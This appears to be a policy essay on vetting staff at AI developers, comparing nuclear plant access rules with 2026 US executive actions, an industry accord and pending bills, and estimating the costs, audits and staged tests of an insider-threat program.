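A contractor can carry out almost all of the investigation of a plant worker, from phoning former employers to arranging the psychological assessment. But under the Code of Federal Regulations, only the company that holds the plant's license may grant unescorted access. If the contractor misses a forged work history, the company is still responsible, and the NRC can fine it or suspend its license to run the reactor. The company must grant access to anyone the NRC has certified as suitable.

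The company also depends on the government for criminal records. Section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1986, requires the company to fingerprint anyone who will have unescorted access to the plant and to send the prints to the FBI through the NRC. The company pays for the search and may use the results only to decide whether to grant access. It can't refuse someone solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal or dismissed charges, and before a final refusal it must give the person a chance to correct or explain the record.

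AI developers have no such statute, but Congress could pass one without requiring them to be licensed. It would have to choose an agency to forward the fingerprints and define which jobs qualify. It could copy the limits on use almost word for word.

People who vet others also need to be vetted. An outside investigator who gathers information for a plant must pass checks of identity, credit, character, local criminal records and three years of employment history. Psychologists, file reviewers and database managers need either full authorization or an evaluation nearly as thorough. A developer that hired a screening firm should ask for the same checks on the firm's staff, who would know which researchers have debts or vulnerable relatives.

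The company must audit its whole program about every 24 months and the services of off-site contractors about every 12 months. If problems become more frequent or more serious, it must consider auditing sooner. The auditors must examine whether the program is effective, and at least one of them must have practical experience with such programs. No auditor may answer to the program's managers or help run the program. The auditors must send senior management a report that identifies the cause of each problem.

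A nuclear company's contracts must let it inspect a contractor without warning and take away copies of the contractor's records. Several plants can share one audit of a contractor, as long as each plant covers whatever the shared audit left out. AI developers that used the same screening firm could also share audits, which would raise far fewer problems than sharing files on individual researchers.

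These auditors may be company employees, so the NRC provides the outside check. Its representatives can see workers' files without the workers' consent and can examine the shared database. The NRC recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, so the plants largely pay for their own inspectors.

### What Washington has offered AI developers

AI developers hold no license that the government could revoke, and the administration has opposed creating one. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine powerful new models before other trusted partners receive them. The order prohibits a mandatory licensing or approval process for new models, according to Defense One (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary process could leave gaps if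 major developers decline to take part. None of the order's tasks listed in that report involves vetting developers' staff.

Three days later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) made the one explicit offer of help. It directed the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, by October 3. These "may include" sharing intelligence about threats, staging joint attacks on AI systems, improving data center security and "assisting with personnel vetting".

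The memorandum devotes only those four words to vetting. It doesn't specify which records the agencies would search, who would make the decision, what the employee would learn or who would pay. It also gives companies no right to demand the help.

No vetting partnership appears to have become public since the deadline. The memorandum assigned the work to the NSA's AI Security Center, which has since changed its name to follow Trump's order that agencies call AI "super intelligence". The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes partnerships with industry on vulnerabilities and good security practice but does not mention vetting. Agencies may have started the work without announcing it, since it is easy to keep secret.

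Keeping the vetting criteria secret would itself be a problem. In August the White House declined to publish its framework for evaluating AI models, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026). Secret vetting criteria would be harder to defend than a secret evaluation framework, because employees couldn't know what might make them lose access.

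On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
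3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

All four layers address model behavior, and none covers staff vetting. The last three still resemble what nuclear plants do, and a developer could ask the same auditor and board committee to examine its access program too.

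The accord carries no penalty, however. It creates no regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), and Trump called it only morally binding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was just "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). A developer that ignored an audit finding would mainly risk embarrassment, whereas a nuclear plant would risk its license.

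Congress could change that. By early December, members had put forward three major proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, but none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The bills mainly cover the testing and release of models, not the people who build them.

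Two of the bills could still support an access program. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That approval would work much like a license if the regulator could withhold it over poor insider security. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could inspect access lists and audit reports if Congress gave them that job.

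### Three ways to decide

At a nuclear plant, the government supplies some of the information and the company makes the decision. An AI developer could copy this arrangement, decide entirely by itself, or leave the decision to the government:

| | Company alone | Company with government help | Government clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to intelligence | Public records, references and whatever it can buy | Warnings or recommendations from agencies | Government files, including secret ones |
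| Speed | Days or weeks | Depends on the agency | Often months |
| Independence from the company | Low without outside audits | Moderate | High |
| Main risk of abuse | Punishing critics, or approving people the company badly needs | Agencies steering the company with advice nobody can check | Officials deciding who may work in private research |

The case for involving the government is that it has intelligence employers lack. For example, US intelligence agencies might suspect that an executive's partner has been recruited by a foreign intelligence service. A credit report or a reference call would be very unlikely to reveal this.

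The case also raises the question of who can act on a warning about a senior executive. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, says an executive may be too emotionally invested to listen by the time a security officer speaks up. A reviewing official who works for the chief executive can't easily suspend that person's access. A developer should therefore send any concern about a senior executive directly to the independent board committee that the accord calls for.

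Government involvement could also give officials leverage over developers. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. A developer could end up arguing with the government over military use while waiting for it to vet the developer's most important staff. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", so the political pressure is real. Nothing suggests that officials have used vetting as leverage, but they could do so simply by delaying it.

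Full clearances also generally require US citizenship, so they would shut out many of the foreign researchers that American developers rely on, including permanent residents, whom export law treats like citizens. They make sense for people who handle classified information, and perhaps for a developer that expects its weights to be a top-priority target for the most capable states.

For the illustrative developer with 4,000 employees, government help seems worth seeking for the 25 people who can move model weights and for some of the 625 who can change training or safeguards. The agency could keep its sources secret, as Just Security proposes, but it should put its recommendation in writing and state how confident it is. Without a record, an agency able to veto people would have the power of a clearance system but not follow its procedures. The company should make the final decision and record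 its reasons, and the outside auditor should be able to read both the recommendation and the company's reasons.

The company alone should decide whether to grant access to the 1,350 people in tier 2. Asking an agency to check its files for all of them would give the government a register of AI researchers that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal. The Congressional Research Service has a similar worry about the model details that the government may collect in federal systems under Executive Order 14409.

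A developer can also use the government's criteria without access to its files. A Just Security article suggests adapting SEAD-4, the federal guidelines for security clearances, for the most sensitive jobs. The criteria include foreign influence, preference for another country and financial vulnerability.

### What it costs and how long it takes

The nuclear rule sets no deadline for a first investigation, but the 30-day limit on using the results has much the same effect, because a plant that takes longer has to repeat its early checks. Each company pays for its own investigations, so there is no standard price.

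Federal clearances are slower. Around 2024, the whole process for a top-secret clearance commonly took about eight months, and the investigation cost the sponsoring agency roughly $5,000 to $6,000. These figures may be going out of date. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an official at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency describes trying to have AI make many small decisions and then pass the result up to a human. Quick checks would remove the objection that clearances take too long.

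The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that existing clearance and hiring procedures can't bring outside AI experts into government quickly enough for a national security crisis. A developer that depended on the same procedures could face similar delays whenever it hired.

The number of people waiting at any time equals the number who apply each year multiplied by the wait in years. The illustrative developer fills 400 sensitive jobs a year. If each check takes 30 days, about 33 people are waiting, and most can do ordinary work in the meantime. If each takes eight months, 267 are waiting, or more than one in eight of the people in tiers 2 to 4. The developer hires only five people a year into tier 4, so if only that tier needs clearance, about three are waiting even at eight months per check. At $5,500 each, clearing all 2,000 people in tiers 2 to 4 would cost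 $11 million, but clearing only the 25 in tier 4 would cost less than $140,000.

Running the program inside the company would take more labor than money. The table assumes that a first investigation takes six hours in tier 2, 15 in tier 3 and 40 in tier 4. It also assumes that four auditors spend three weeks on an audit every two years and that the company runs 20 staged tests a year at ten hours each.

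| Task | Number a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| First investigations | 400 | 3,695 |
| Rechecks | 503 | 2,080 |
| Alerts from monitoring software | 2,500 | 1,875 |
| Reviews of departing staff | 400 | 1,200 |
| Audits and staged tests | 20 tests, and one audit every two years | 440 |
| Appeals | 20 | 900 |
| Managers' interviews, twice a year | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | | 13,190 |

The total is the working time of six or seven people, or less than 0.2% of the company's hours. Excluding the appeals and interviews, which other staff would mostly handle, the security work would occupy about five people. Ma reports that most counterintelligence jobs at AI companies pay between $200,000 and $500,000, so five salaries would total $1 million to $2.5 million a year. Benefits, software and outside firms' fees would add to that.

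Developers already spend more than this on related work. Ma reports that Anthropic posted 33 such jobs in 2026. If all of them have been filled and pay within the usual range, the salaries alone cost between $6.6 million and $16.5 million a year. Nvidia has hired 16 people for similar work.

The estimate leaves out costs to the developer's research. Answering requests from other compartments could by itself take nearly as many hours as all the security team's work. A smaller security team would save little, so a developer trying to save money should look first at how many people need authorization and how quickly it answers their requests.

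### Testing more than the paperwork

An auditor who finds a signed consent form in every file has learned that the staff collect signatures. The NRC doesn't judge a plant's guards by their paperwork alone; it also has teams stage mock attacks on the plant. A developer can test its access program in the same spirit, and it can go beyond the staged thefts of decoy files that test its monitoring software:

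- **Hiring.** Authorized testers apply for sensitive jobs with an invented degree or a false identity. The auditor records which check catches them, if any does.
- **Reporting.** An employee who has agreed to take part asks a colleague for a password. The auditor measures whether the colleague reports it and how many hours pass before the reviewing official knows.
- **Departures.** Testers try the badges and accounts of people who left the month before.
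- **Decisions.** Two reviewing officials separately judge the same set of old files, with the names removed.

Only a few people should know about a test in advance, and the results should go to the board committee as well as the security team. A colleague who hands over a password during a test should get more training rather than a disciplinary record.

A small test can miss accounts that were left open. If testers try 50 old accounts and find every one closed, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%, because at that rate a sample of 50 would turn up no failures about one time in 20. Among the 400 people who leave sensitive jobs each year, a 6% failure rate would mean 24 open accounts.

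A high rate of agreement between officials can also be misleading. If two officials each granted access at random in 90% of cases, they would still agree 82% of the time, with both saying yes in 81% of cases and both saying no in 1%. The auditor should therefore test agreement mostly on difficult files. If the officials often disagree on those, an applicant's chances depend on who reads the file, and the company needs clearer criteria.

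### Why few detected insiders proves little

A developer that catches no insiders in a year may have none. It may also have several and be bad at finding them.

Suppose the board thinks it equally likely that the company has no insiders or that it has three, and that the security team has a 10% chance of catching each one in a given year. If there are three, the chance of catching none is 0.9³, or about 73%. A year without a detection therefore lowers the probability of three insiders only from 50% to about 42%. If the team had an 80% chance of catching each one, a year without a detection would lower it to less than 1%.

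A company can learn very little from the number of insiders it catches until it knows how good it is at catching them, and staged tests are the best available way to find out.

A developer should also correct its figures for earlier years when it discovers an old case, and record how long each case went unnoticed. If Google had reported on 2022 that December, it would have missed Linwei Ding's uploads.

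The count can also rise because detection has improved. A company that installs better logs might catch four insiders the next year instead of one, even if the number of insiders hasn't changed. If the board treated the increase as a failure, it would give the security team a reason to stop looking for insiders.
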